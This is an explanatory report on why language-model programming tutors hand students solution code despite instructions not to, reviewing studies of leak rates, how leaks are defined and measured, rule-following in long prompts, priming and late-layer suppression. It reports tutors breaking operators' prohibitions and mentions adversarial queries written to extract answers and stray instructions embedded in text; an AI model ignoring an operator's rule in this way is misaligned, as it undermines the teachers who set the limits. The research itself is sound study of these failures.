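# Why language models give students solution code when told not to, and how prompts and output checks can stop it

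## What does it mean to ask a model for help without the solution?

Many programming courses now let students ask a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, about their exercises. The student submits code that does not work, and the model explains in ordinary language what might be wrong. Teachers mostly want the model to help as a good teaching assistant would, by finding the problem, explaining it and leaving the student to fix it. So they add an instruction such as "do not include corrected code". A *prohibition* is an instruction that names what the model must not output. A *tutor*, in this report, is a language model set up to help students with exercises and instructed not to give the solution.

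Models often supply the solution even when told not to, as Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests*. Writing about a course whose newest hints come from GPT-5.5, Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues (2026) still cite that kind of failure in *It's Complicated* as a reason to test feedback on the actual model and exercises. But whether a reply breaks the rule depends on what counts as "the solution", and the people who build and study tutors disagree about that.

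### One exercise and two replies

Hellas and colleagues worked with help requests from an open online course at Aalto University in Finland. One of the exercises that students most often asked about, "Average of entered numbers", calls for a program that reads numbers until the user types 0 and then prints their average, or prints a fixed message if the user entered no numbers. The Aalto course teaches the language Dart. In Python, a student's attempt might look like this:

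```python
total = 0
count = 0
number = int(input())
while number != 0:
    total = total + number
    count = count + 1
    number = int(input())
print(total / count)
```

The loop works. If the user types 4, 8 and 0, the program prints 6.0. But if the user types 0 first, the loop never runs, `count` stays at 0, and Python stops with an error when the last line tries to divide by it. The student overlooked the second half of the exercise, or perhaps saw it and did not know where to put it.

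A good hint for this student could read:

> Your loop correctly adds up the numbers and stops at 0. Now reread the end of the exercise, about what to print if there are no numbers. Before you change anything, suppose the first thing the user types is 0. Go through your program line by line on paper, writing down what `total` and `count` hold at each step. What happens when you reach the last line?

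Several recent tutors take this approach. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, has the tutor point to the problem area and ask one leading question, without naming the bug or the fix. The prompt in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) instructs the tutor to quote the task's own words back to the learner and point to the one spot where the answer lies: "Point at it; do not resolve it". Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues (2024), in *Howzat?*, asked 44 Java teachers to rank hints without telling them which came from people and which from models. The teachers preferred hints of 80 to 160 words, in language that an American ninth-grader could read, and disliked hints that offered a different approach to the problem.

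The same student might instead get this:

> You're very close! Your program crashes when the user enters no numbers, because `count` is still 0 and you divide by it. Here is the corrected code:
>
> ```python
> total = 0
> count = 0
> number = int(input())
> while number != 0:
>     total = total + number
>     count = count + 1
>     number = int(input())
> if count == 0:
>     print("No numbers entered.")
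> else:
>     print(total / count)
> ```

This reply is correct, and a working programmer would prefer it to the hint, but the student can now paste eleven lines into the submission box and move on. Real replies look much like it. Hellas and colleagues reproduce one from a near-identical exercise about long jumps. The student had written only a few lines, one of which contained a syntax error. The reply contained praise for the student's use of a loop, a walkthrough of each missing piece, and, at the end, a full program.

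### How a model writes a reply

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its input is a stretch of text. Its output is a probability for every *token* that could come next, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again on the longer text. Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues (2023), in *CodeHelp*, describe this as repeatedly predicting the next word in a sequence. If $x$ is the text the model starts from (the *prompt*) and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

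$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

Each token depends on the prompt and everything already in the reply. Once the model has written "Here is the corrected code:", a program is by far the most likely thing to come next. Newer "reasoning" models generate working text that students normally do not see before they generate the answer, but they produce it in the same way.

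A model usually picks each token partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a hint on one run and a program on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Hellas and colleagues set it to 0, which makes the model pick the most likely token nearly every time.

The model learns the probabilities in two broad stages of training. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, from which it learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming. At that stage the model continues text, so it might well follow a student's question with another question. Developers then train it further to carry out requests written in ordinary language, which produces an *instruction-tuned model*, the kind that nearly every tutor runs on.

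A prohibition is one more sentence in $x$, and it works to the extent that it makes solution code less probable at each step. The model has no separate component that stores the rule and checks the finished reply against it, so any such check has to be built outside the model.

### What goes into a tutor's prompt

A tutor's prompt usually contains the exercise text, the student's code, a question, and an instruction not to give the solution. Hellas and colleagues put them in that order. They wrote the question in the first person, as if the student were explaining that the code does not work as expected and asking for suggestions. They ended it with a request to leave out "a model solution, the corrected code, or automated tests". They omitted the text of the students' own help requests because it seldom conveyed more than that the student was stuck.

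Prompts that ask for help without the solution vary greatly in length. For a Python course in autumn 2025, Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, used a very short one. They supplied the problem and the code, asked for a brief hint about one important issue, and added "Do not suggest code changes." Pisan's tutor for two data structures courses starts from about 160,000 characters of fixed text, much of it meant to reproduce the instructor's teaching style. At every turn, the software also adds a short instruction that sets how much help the tutor may give in that turn.

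Some prompts include more information about the exercise. *Patterns of Student Help-Seeking When Using a Large Language Model-Powered Programming Assistant* (Sheese, Liffiton and colleagues, 2023) describes CodeHelp, a web tool whose form has a separate box for the error message. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues, 2026), the prompt includes the teacher's sample solution and an order not to show or quote it. The model can compare the student's code against the sample, but it can also copy the sample.

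The prohibition can go in the *system prompt* or in the user's message, which chat models accept separately. The system prompt is text that the tool's operator places before the conversation to set the model's behaviour, and the student normally never sees it. The user's message is whatever the student sends. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, gives the operator's instructions priority over the user's input. It compares the operator's text to a function in a program and the user's text to the function's arguments, because the operator supplies the rules and the user supplies the material they apply to. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command", a framework for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict.

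For the averaging exercise, the operator could put the exercise text and the prohibition in the system prompt, and the student's eight lines and question in the user's message. If the student then types "just give me the code", the teacher's rule should outrank the request. A prohibition in the user's message carries only the same authority as anything else the student types. CodeHelp forbids example code in the instructions around the student's query, and its software also adds a sentence to the end of the student's question: "Please do not write any example code in your response." The model receives both the system prompt and the user's message as text, so whether it gives one priority over the other depends on its training.

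### Four things people call "the solution"

"Don't give the solution" can rule out at least four different things. In the averaging exercise they look like this:

- **Any code at all.** Even `if x > 10:`, in a general explanation of how conditions work, would break the rule.
- **A corrected fragment.** The four lines from `if count == 0:` to the end, which replace the student's last line.
- **A complete working program.** All eleven lines of the leaking reply. Teachers call this a *model solution* ("model" as in exemplary): code that a student could submit as a complete or nearly complete answer.
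- **A description precise enough to type in.** "Before the last line, check whether `count` equals 0. If it does, print the message. Otherwise print `total` divided by `count`."

The four-line fragment differs less from the complete program than it seems to, because this student already has seven correct lines and the fragment is all the work that was left. The description leaves only the translation into Python, which may be real work for a student in the second week of a course but almost none for one in the tenth. How much a reply gives away therefore depends on what the student has already written and knows how to do, which a rule about the reply's form can't take into account.

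Tools and studies differ on what counts as giving away the solution. Hellas and colleagues recorded whether each reply included code and, separately, whether that code amounted to a model solution, so the same replies yield two failure rates. Liffiton and colleagues set out to exclude complete solutions that a student can copy without thinking. The working rule in CodeHelp is stricter than that about code but allows detailed explanations in words. In one exchange that Sheese and colleagues print, a student pasted in an assignment to write a function that removes the middle one or two characters of a string. The reply contained no program, but it explained the whole algorithm: find the length with `len()`, test whether it is even or odd with an `if` statement, and cut out the middle by slicing.

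Kazemitabaar, Henley and colleagues (2024) made a similar choice in *CodeAid*, for a C programming course with about 700 students. Their assistant generates a corrected program but hides it from the student. The student instead sees either suggested fixes described in words or pseudo-code, which lays out a program's steps in structured near-English. Kazemitabaar and colleagues concede that the more specific pseudo-code may have revealed the idea behind an assignment.

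Other designs rank kinds of help on a *hint ladder*, with the least revealing at the bottom. Xiao, Hou and Stamper (2024), in *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices*, use four levels: where to focus, what to do next in words, example code for a similar step, and the exact code for the student's next step. The last is a corrected fragment, which their system treats as legitimate help. Pisan's ladder has eight rungs, from encouragement to the full program, and allows no code on the lowest five. On the low rungs, Pisan also counts naming the exact bug, such as telling the student that they wrote "less than or equal" where they needed "less than", as giving the answer.

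A reply can meet one of these standards and fail another. Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues forbid code in their prompts, and one of their sample replies advises the student to replace `PEEK` with `"PEEK"` in a condition. That reply contains no program to copy, but it leaves the student nothing to work out.

### Leakage, and two places to stop it

*Solution leakage* is a reply that gives the student the solution, in code or in words, when the operator told the tutor to withhold it. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, defines leakage as unauthorised disclosure and notes that the same text can be appropriate in a worked solution that the teacher has approved. The definition covers the final answer, the decisive step, and help that narrows the search so far that the learner no longer constructs the key step.

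Some definitions of a leak are narrower and others are wider. *In-Place Feedback* (2025), which concerns feedback given to a language model rather than to a student, counts only an explicit statement of the true answer. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of tutors across school subjects, counts part of the answer, a key intermediate result, or an equivalent form, so a tutor that offers "20 + 4" for 2 × 12 has leaked the answer. Confirming what the student has already worked out does not count. If our student writes "so `count` is 0 and I'm dividing by it?", the tutor can say yes. The *leak rate* is the share of replies or conversations in which the solution leaks, as each study defines it, so leak rates are comparable only if the definitions match.

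Attempts to lower the leak rate act on either the prompt or the reply. *Prompt redesign* changes the wording, order or content of the text the model receives. It is part of prompt engineering, which OpenAI defines as writing effective instructions so that a model consistently produces what one needs, though it warns that output varies from run to run. *Post-processing* is anything done to the reply before the student sees it.

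The simplest post-processing looks for a *code block*, a passage of code set off by Markdown fences. Markdown is a plain-text notation for formatting, and its fences are lines of three backticks before and after the code. Software can find these easily, so Hellas and colleagues suggested a program that would remove the code before the student saw the reply. Liffiton and colleagues explain that CodeHelp instead has a language model rewrite the reply, because the text around a deleted block may refer to the missing code. For example, if the code block were deleted from the leaking reply above, the reply would end with "Here is the corrected code:" and a blank space, and the student could still read in the previous sentence that `count` is 0 and that the program divides by it.

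## How often do models give the solution after being told not to?

In March 2023, GPT-3.5 gave a model solution in about two out of three replies, despite an instruction not to. Hellas and colleagues made this first measurement with real requests for help. Students in the Aalto course pressed a "Request help" button 831 times during 2022. The researchers randomly drew ten requests from each of the fifteen exercises with the most requests, 150 in all. They put each student's code into the prompt described above, GPT-3.5 wrote one reply to each at temperature 0, and one researcher scored the replies.

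Of the 150 replies, 99% contained code and 65% contained a model solution. None contained automated tests, which the prompt also ruled out, though GPT-3.5 might not have written any even without being told not to. Hellas and colleagues did not run the same requests without the instruction against giving solutions, so it's unclear from their figures how many solutions it prevented. They describe the instruction's effect only as "limited".

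They considered fewer than ten of the 150 replies fit to show a student unedited. Leaked solutions explain much of that, but about 50 replies contained no model solution, and more than 40 of those must have failed for some other reason. Many contained shorter pieces of code, and 48% of all replies reported a bug that did not exist. GPT-3.5 also often wrote solution-like code when it had missed the student's real mistakes, so a student could receive nearly a full answer with no explanation of what had gone wrong.

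With 150 replies, chance alone could move the 65% by about 8 percentage points either way:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times 0.35}{150}}\approx 0.076$$

That gives a range of roughly 57% to 73%. The formula assumes the requests are independent, but ten came from each of fifteen exercises, so the uncertainty about beginners' exercises in general is larger. The range also doesn't account for any mistakes by the one person who did the scoring.

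Hellas and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with Codex, an older OpenAI model specialised in code, and tried prompts in Finnish as well as English. They used two requests per exercise, so each row below covers 30 replies.

| Model and prompt language | Contained code | Contained a model solution | Found at least one real problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 100% | 67% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5, Finnish | 90% | 70% | 90% |
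| Codex, English | 33% | 13% | 70% |
| Codex, Finnish | 67% | 40% | 33% |

GPT-3.5 leaked about as often in English (20 replies) as in Finnish (21). Codex leaked in only 4 of 30 English replies, but a low leak rate can simply mean that the model is not much help. Codex found all the problems in a student's program only 13% of the time, against 57% for GPT-3.5, and 60% of its replies contained repeated or superfluous text.

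### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini

These results are now dated. Hellas and colleagues got access to GPT-4 after finishing their analysis, and their informal impression was that it did somewhat better but still had the problems. Later papers report lower figures, and one of the best known, 48%, comes from the same release of GPT-3.5.

*dcc --help* (Taylor, Renzella and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that explains error messages to students at the University of New South Wales. The tool's system prompt contained the lines "Do not fix the program. Do not provide code." The user's message ended with another reminder not to write code for the student. Students used the tool more than 64,000 times in ten weeks, and four reviewers examined a random sample of 400 explanations. They found code that gave too much help in 48% of the explanations of compile-time errors, which appear before the program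 runs, and in 49% of those for run-time errors. This result is often quoted second-hand. For example, *Scaling CS1 Support with Compiler-Integrated Conversational AI* (Renzella, Vassar and colleagues, 2024) cites it to justify adding safeguards to DCC Sidekick, a chat tool for students learning C.

The gap between 65% and 48% is too large to put down to chance, but the repeated prohibition may not be the cause, because the task changed too. A student with an error message often needs to change only one line, so the model may have no reason to write out a whole program. Taylor and colleagues print a sample explanation for a program that reads `numbers[0]` before giving it a value. The explanation contains no separate block of code, but it tells the student to add `numbers[0] = 0;` before the print statement, which is the entire fix.

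*MathDial* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT revealed the solution 66% of the time when asked to act as a school mathematics tutor. This is close to the Aalto figure of 65%, but only by coincidence, because the two studies measured quite different things. For *MathDial*, three experts each rated 50 replies. The prompt did not explicitly forbid giving the solution, but described the tutor as someone who "dislikes giving out direct answers to students". It also included the correct solution, which Hellas and colleagues had left out of their own prompt because replies tended to echo it.

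The lower figures for programming tutors come from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *EduGuard*. Two instructors and three teaching assistants wrote 600 queries of the kind that beginners send, and labelled each with the amount of help that the tutor could give. The leak rate was

$$L=\frac{\text{replies that broke the limit}}{\text{queries with a limit}}.$$

With a strongly worded prompt about guiding students and academic integrity, GPT-4o-mini leaked solution code on 22.7% of the restricted queries (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 27.6%). Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, leaked it on 25.4% (20.7% to 30.5%). When Hossain and colleagues gave the Llama model passages from the course materials but no rules about how much to help, it leaked on 31.2%. In one example, it answered a request for a lab assignment with nearly complete code drawn from the lab instructions.

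The 600 queries include 60 adversarial ones, written to extract a direct answer, and the published rates do not separate these from the rest. The width of the confidence intervals implies about 300 restricted queries, and so about 68 leaks for GPT-4o-mini. If all 60 adversarial queries were among those 300, the leak rate on the other 240 or so could be anywhere from 3%, if every adversarial query produced a leak, to 28%, if none did. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on 150 questions that people had posted on public forums about CS50, Harvard's introductory course, and it leaked on 19.6% of the restricted ones. This is better evidence about ordinary requests, though the confidence interval runs from 12.7% to 27.2%. Both models date from 2024, so these figures, published in 2026, describe fairly old technology.

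### Models from 2025 and 2026

There is less evidence on newer models, and the clearest result comes from chemistry. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, took 150 moments from real tutoring sessions when a student had made an error, sounded unsure or asked for help. They had GPT-5.6 reply to each under two prompts. It gave a direct answer in 50.7% of replies when told only to respond as a tutor, and in none of the 150 when also told to guide the student toward the solution instead of giving the answer. The true rate under the second prompt is therefore probably below 2%.

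The 2023 study lacked this comparison, and here one sentence in the prompt made a very large difference. All the guided replies contained a follow-up question. But "direct answer" is only a rough measure of leaks. Ahtisham and colleagues define it as responding directly to the student's explicit question or request for information, which could include giving a harmless fact. The measure can also miss replies that give away much of the solution. In one of their examples, the student must find how many atoms of cobalt-60 are in a mixture of two isotopes, and wrongly thinks that the average mass is greater than the mass of either isotope. The guided reply asks how to express the fraction of cobalt-59 if *x* is the fraction of cobalt-60, and how the two fractions and masses produce the average. It counts only as a follow-up question, even though it lays out most of the equation. Kadir, whose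 definition of leakage includes help that leaves the learner no key step to construct, might well count it as a leak.

In the same study, the tutor that the students had used gave direct answers in 19.3% of the same 150 cases. It ran on GPT-4o with a long prompt telling it never to solve the problem. Both the model and the prompt differ from those of the guided GPT-5.6 version, so comparing the two tutors can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt.

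In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), people compared tutors' replies to 35 mathematics dialogues. When they preferred a much smaller model trained for tutoring to GPT-5, their most common reasons were that GPT-5 revealed the final answer and supported the student's reasoning less effectively. So a strong model from 2025 could still give away more than a specialised one, but these preferences don't show what share of GPT-5's replies revealed the answer.

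None of these studies repeats the Aalto measurement on a newer model. GPT-5.6's result of zero is encouraging for a teacher writing a similar instruction today, but it comes from planning chemistry problems, where the answer a model might give away is an explanation or an equation. A beginner's broken program, with eight lines of code already in the prompt, may be a harder case.

### Why the figures do not form a trend

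The rates seem to fall with each later publication, from about two-thirds to a quarter and then to zero. Newer models may well follow the instruction better, but almost everything else also differed between the studies, and those differences could explain the fall too.

| Study | Model | Whose requests | What counted | Scorer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellas and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Students with failing programs | A model solution in code | One researcher | 65% |
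| Taylor and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Students with error messages | Solution code | Four reviewers | 48–49% |
| Macina and colleagues | ChatGPT | Simulated pupils | Revealing the solution | Three experts | 66% |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Staff writing as students | More help than the label allowed | Labels and rules | 22.7% |
| Ahtisham and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | Chemistry students | A direct answer | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% |

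The definition of a leak can affect the measured rate more than the choice of model does. In a separate experiment, Macina and colleagues had ChatGPT tutor a simulated pupil through whole conversations, and counted a leak only if the tutor stated the final answer before the pupil had reached it. This happened in 16% of conversations within five turns and 32% within ten. A conversation offers more chances to leak than a single reply, so one would expect a rate above 66%. The narrower definition is probably the main reason the ten-turn rate was only about half that. The rate for human teachers also depends on the definition. By this measure, they told the answer in 4% of conversations within ten turns, but they reported having revealed most of the answer in about 14%.

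The unit matters just as much. Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang (2026), in *SocraticRepair*, had GPT-4o tutor simulated students through 53 Python debugging problems, with three styles of student for each. These students could be confused, mistaken or off topic, but their scripts did not have them press for the answer. GPT-4o disclosed the solution too early in 59 of its 794 replies, or 7.4%. Those 59 replies fell in 53 of the 159 conversations, so one conversation in three contained a leak. Both numbers are correct, and they describe the same data. If each reply leaks independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one leak in $n$ replies is

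$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The conversations averaged five replies. With $p=0.074$, the formula gives 32%, close to the 33% that Kopytskyi and colleagues observed. For a student, the rate per conversation is usually more useful than the rate per reply, because one leak is enough to end the exercise.

Scorers also disagree with one another. Researchers often measure their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Taylor and colleagues' reviewers reached 0.73 on whether an explanation contained the solution, the highest agreement on any of their questions. Macina and colleagues' experts reached only 0.34 on how much room a reply left the pupil to think. Scorers seem to agree more easily on whether code is present than on whether a hint goes too far.

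Larger studies often use a *judge*, a second language model that decides whether each reply breaks the rules. *AdaTutor* (2026) reports that a judge found the correct final answer in none of 180 tutoring replies from Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, and that people agreed on all 20 of the replies they checked. But finding no leaks in 20 replies is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 14%. The definition of a leak was also narrow, since it excluded giving the answer to a closely analogous example. The mathematics study that compared GPT-5 with a smaller tutor found only moderate agreement (kappa 0.44) between GPT-5 as a judge and human raters on the broader question of which reply was better.

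Hossain and colleagues scored replies using labels based on what the instructors had allowed for each query, so a complete program broke the rules for one query and was acceptable for another. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the measure partly circular, so they added rule-based checks for complete runnable code, bare final answers and step-by-step completion of an assignment. Their labels suit a teacher who permits different help at different times, but another course could label the same queries differently and get a different leak rate from identical replies.

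The rate also depends on the exercise. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2024) points out that tutors struggle to guide a pupil without revealing the answer when the problem is a single multiplication or addition. Similarly, *Open, Small, Rigmarole* (2025), a study of feedback on short programs from a small Llama model, found full solution code in every reply about a simple loop but in 84% of replies about a queue, a data structure that releases items in the order they arrived. These figures measure how often the feedback contained solution code, not how often the model broke an instruction.

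### What a comparable measurement would fix

A fair comparison would give every model the same student programs, exercise texts and prompt, and record the exact model version. It would also run each request without the prohibition, because a low rate might only mean that the model rarely writes solutions for that kind of exercise. It would collect several replies to each request, since most tutors do not run at temperature 0.

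The scorers would record four things separately: any code, a corrected fragment, a complete program, and a description in words precise enough to type in as code. Readers could then apply their own course's standard. Software could do some of the scoring by pasting the reply's code into the student's program and running the exercise's automated tests. That would catch the four-line fragment that finishes the averaging exercise, which a search for complete programs would miss. People would still have to score the descriptions, with at least two reading the same replies. A judge could score the rest once the researchers knew how often it missed leaks that people had found.

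For conversations, the study would fix the number of turns and the student's script, and report the share of replies and the share of conversations that gave away the solution. It would keep requests from cooperative students separate from attempts to extract the answer. The scorers would also record whether each reply identified the student's real mistake, so that a model like Codex could not score well just by being unhelpful.

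Such a study would have to be larger than the early ones. If the true leak rate is now 5%, a sample of 150 independent replies gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points, too wide to distinguish a tutor that leaks 5% of the time from one that leaks 2.5% of the time. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 1,800 replies.

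## Why does a model write code it was told not to write?

Most of the evidence about causes comes from tasks simpler than tutoring. For example, researchers have forbidden models to use a particular word, or added more and more rules to system prompts. The results suggest several reasons why a tutoring model might give away a solution. Some of these reasons fit the 2023 Aalto result well, but others can't have contributed to it.

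### A complete program is the likeliest reply to begin with

Developers typically train a model to carry out requests, rather than just continue text, by using examples of good replies and then judgements about which of two replies is better. When someone pastes in a broken program, the better reply is usually the one with working code. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists helpfulness first among its general principles. It also uses code to show why models need default behaviour, since a model asked for code could explain in detail or "simply deliver runnable code". A teacher who wants the code withheld is probably working against much of this training.

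OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, and human agency is now one of the document's five core values. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model trained toward that aim might offer a student more hints even without being told not to write the solution, though the announcement contains no figures on this.

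GPT-5.6 gave direct answers to about half of the chemistry requests that Ahtisham and colleagues tested when it wasn't forbidden to. At Aalto, GPT-3.5 often wrote solution-like code even when it had missed the student's mistakes, as one would expect if it based the code mostly on the exercise and little on the student's attempt.

There is good reason to believe that a model is likely to write a solution before it is told not to, but none of these studies measured how likely for beginners' programs. This also only partly explains why the model disobeys, because the prohibition is supposed to make solutions unlikely.

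### A prohibition lowers the probability, often not by enough

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested how well a prohibition stops a model from giving the answer it would otherwise give. The experiment used 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is ___" and "Spill the ___", that each had one natural single-word answer. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model that anyone can download. One version of each prompt asked for exactly one English word. The other also told the model not to use the expected word, such as "Paris" for the question about France. Rana drew 16 answers to each prompt with the prohibition, 40,000 in all, and counted how many used the forbidden word.

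For each prompt, Rana also calculated $P_0$, the probability that the model would answer with that word if nothing forbade it:

$$P_0=\sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{prompt})\; P(\text{the word ends} \mid \text{prompt}, v).$$

Here $v$ runs over the ways to write the word, with different capitals and with or without a space in front. The second factor rules out longer words, so "Parisian" does not count as "Paris". Violations rose with $P_0$:

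| Chance of the word without the prohibition ($P_0$) | Prompts | Answers that used it despite the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 or higher | 903 | 44% |

Rana summarised the relationship with a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{violation})=\sigma(-2.95+2.76\,P_0),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

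The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula gives $\sigma(-2.674)$, or about 6%, for a word the model would have used one time in ten, and $\sigma(-0.466)$, or about 39%, for a word it would have used nine times in ten. The curve describes averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it.

Telling the model not to use a word worked more often than not, even for the words it was most likely to use. But it failed most often for those words, and for a tutor, the solution is what the model is already most likely to write.

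This may explain why GPT-3.5 wrote model solutions in 65% of its replies at Aalto but never wrote automated tests, though the prompt forbade both. Tests are an unlikely reply to a confused beginner even when the prompt doesn't forbid them.

The curve can't explain why the Aalto figure is so high. Even for a word the model was certain to use ($P_0=1$), the formula gives a violation rate of only 45%. Either the prohibition had less effect on whole programs in GPT-3.5 than on single words in Qwen2.5-7B, or something else made the leaks more common.

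### Where the suppression fails

Rana also looked inside the model, Qwen2.5-7B, which processes text in 28 layers. Each layer modifies the output of the one before. The two main parts of a layer are *attention*, which brings in information from elsewhere in the text, and a *feed-forward network*, which transforms the information at one position. Rana applied the model's final output step to every layer to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. The forbidden word had almost no probability in the first 22 layers. It emerged only in the last six, where the successes and failures also diverged.

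Among the prompts with $P_0$ of at least 0.8, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average when the model complied, and by only 0.19 when it did not. Some of this gap is true by definition, as Rana acknowledges, since a case counts as a failure only if the word stayed probable. But the two groups looked nearly identical when Rana ran the same prompts without the prohibition. With it, the last layer's feed-forward network added 12.4 points to the forbidden word's score in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention subtracted 0.8 points in failures and 1.2 in successes. (These scores, called logits, are what the model converts into probabilities.)

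To test whether the prohibition works through the late layers, Rana ran the model with the prohibition but replaced one layer's values with those from a run without it. When the model had complied, replacing the last layer's values raised the word's probability by 0.38. Replacing those of any of the first 18 layers had almost no effect.

Rana measured nearly the same attention to the words "Do not" in failures and successes when the model chose its answer. This counts against the explanation that the model overlooks those words. The instruction reached the model in both cases, but in the failures it had too little effect on the layers that determine the answer.

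### Does mentioning the solution make it more likely?

Some people suspect that prohibitions backfire because they mention the forbidden thing. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, who may think of a white bear more often after being told not to. The corresponding effect in a model is *priming*, where the word "Paris" in "do not use the word Paris" makes "Paris" a more likely answer.

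Rana found that prohibiting a word can prime the model to use it, but this explains only a minority of the failures. The prohibition raised the forbidden word's probability in 170 of 624 failures (27%) and about 240 of 1,876 successes (13%), so even when the probability rose, the model avoided the word more often than not. Priming was typical only of the 62 failures in which the word had been unlikely to start with. In another 40% of all failures, the prohibition lowered the word's probability, but not enough, and in the remaining third it changed the probability little.

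An earlier version of Rana's paper gave priming a larger role, partly because the model usually attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". The corrected version shows that this happened in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so it can't be the cause of the failures.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence for priming. The researchers gave nine open models 5,000 prompts. Each prompt named a topic, told the model "do not mention" a particular word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The forbidden word was more probable soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text. This effect was strongest when the text in between was about the same topic, and weakest when it repeated earlier text.

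But they measured changes in the word's probability, not how often a model wrote it. They report the change in bits, where each bit is a doubling, so a rise of three bits would take a word from one chance in 10,000 to eight in 10,000. Several of the nine models were also very small or had no training in following instructions, so there was little reason to expect them to obey a prohibition. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, showed little or no rebound.

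The two studies also disagree about where the effect arises. Mann and colleagues disabled individual attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention, and found that those promoting the forbidden word most strongly were in the middle layers. Rana found the decisive differences in the last layers, and replacing the attention output of any single layer changed the probability by at most 0.10. This may be because the models differ, or because producing one word straight away is a different task from avoiding it over a long passage. There is no agreed mechanism yet to look for in a tutor.

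Priming is probably a smaller problem for tutors than it was in either experiment. The instruction "Do not include corrected code" names a kind of text without quoting the program, and Rana suggests that naming a category might avoid the effect, though the experiment did not test this. The instruction could still prime the model indirectly, by making it more likely to write "Here is the corrected code:" and then the program itself. None of these experiments tested this.

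### Prompts with many rules

The rule against writing code is often one of many in the system prompt. A tutor's prompt might also set the tone and length of replies, list forbidden topics, and include instructions for when the student is upset. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how the number of rules affects compliance. They added between 1 and 20 rules of the form "if this happens, output that" to the system prompt of a real application, a choose-your-own-adventure game. Ordinary messages from the player triggered the rules, and a program checked the replies. Nobody tried to trick the model, and none of the rules conflicted.

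Five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, followed rules reasonably well when given only a few, but all of their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew toward 20. The reasoning model o3-mini did best. By comparison, the real system prompts that Mu and colleagues collected contained an average of 5.1 rules clear enough to mark as followed or broken.

Adding rules makes a reply less likely to satisfy all of them, even if the rules don't interfere with one another. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, a reply satisfies all $n$ rules with probability $0.95^n$, which is 77% for 5 rules and 36% for 20. The near-zero pass rates are worse than this, so either each rule was much harder to follow or the rules interfered with one another. Interference is the greater worry for leakage because other rules could make a tutor more likely to break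 the rule against giving code, whereas breaking only a rule about tone gives nothing away.

In another test, Mu and colleagues wrote 239 messages for 14 realistic system prompts and created about half of the cases by adding a list of banned words. GPT-4o passed 65% of all the cases and o3-mini passed 83%. Mu and colleagues broke down the results for two smaller models, and the banned words made the task clearly harder for both. Like those lists, a ban on code applies to the whole reply, so a single slip anywhere breaks it.

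This is a well-supported reason to expect trouble with very long prompts such as Pisan's. It can't explain the Aalto result, where the instructions were a few sentences long. Mu and colleagues tested models that were current in early 2025, and newer ones may handle far more rules. A teacher could test whether the other instructions are causing the problem by running the same student requests with the full system prompt and with the prohibition alone.

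### The exercise text is also an instruction

The averaging exercise might begin "Write a program that reads numbers until the user types 0." A tutor's prompt normally includes that sentence so that the model knows what the student is trying to do. But the sentence is also a request for a program, addressed to whoever reads it, and developers have trained the model to carry out requests. The prompt then contains instructions both to write the program and not to write it.

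*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures a closely related failure. In its test, a model performs a task on a piece of text, such as translating it or extracting names and dates. The text also contains three stray remarks that look like instructions, such as a comment to revise a paragraph or a leftover "Output as JSON", which the model should treat as part of the text. The model passes only if it completes the task, keeps the format intact and acts on none of the remarks.

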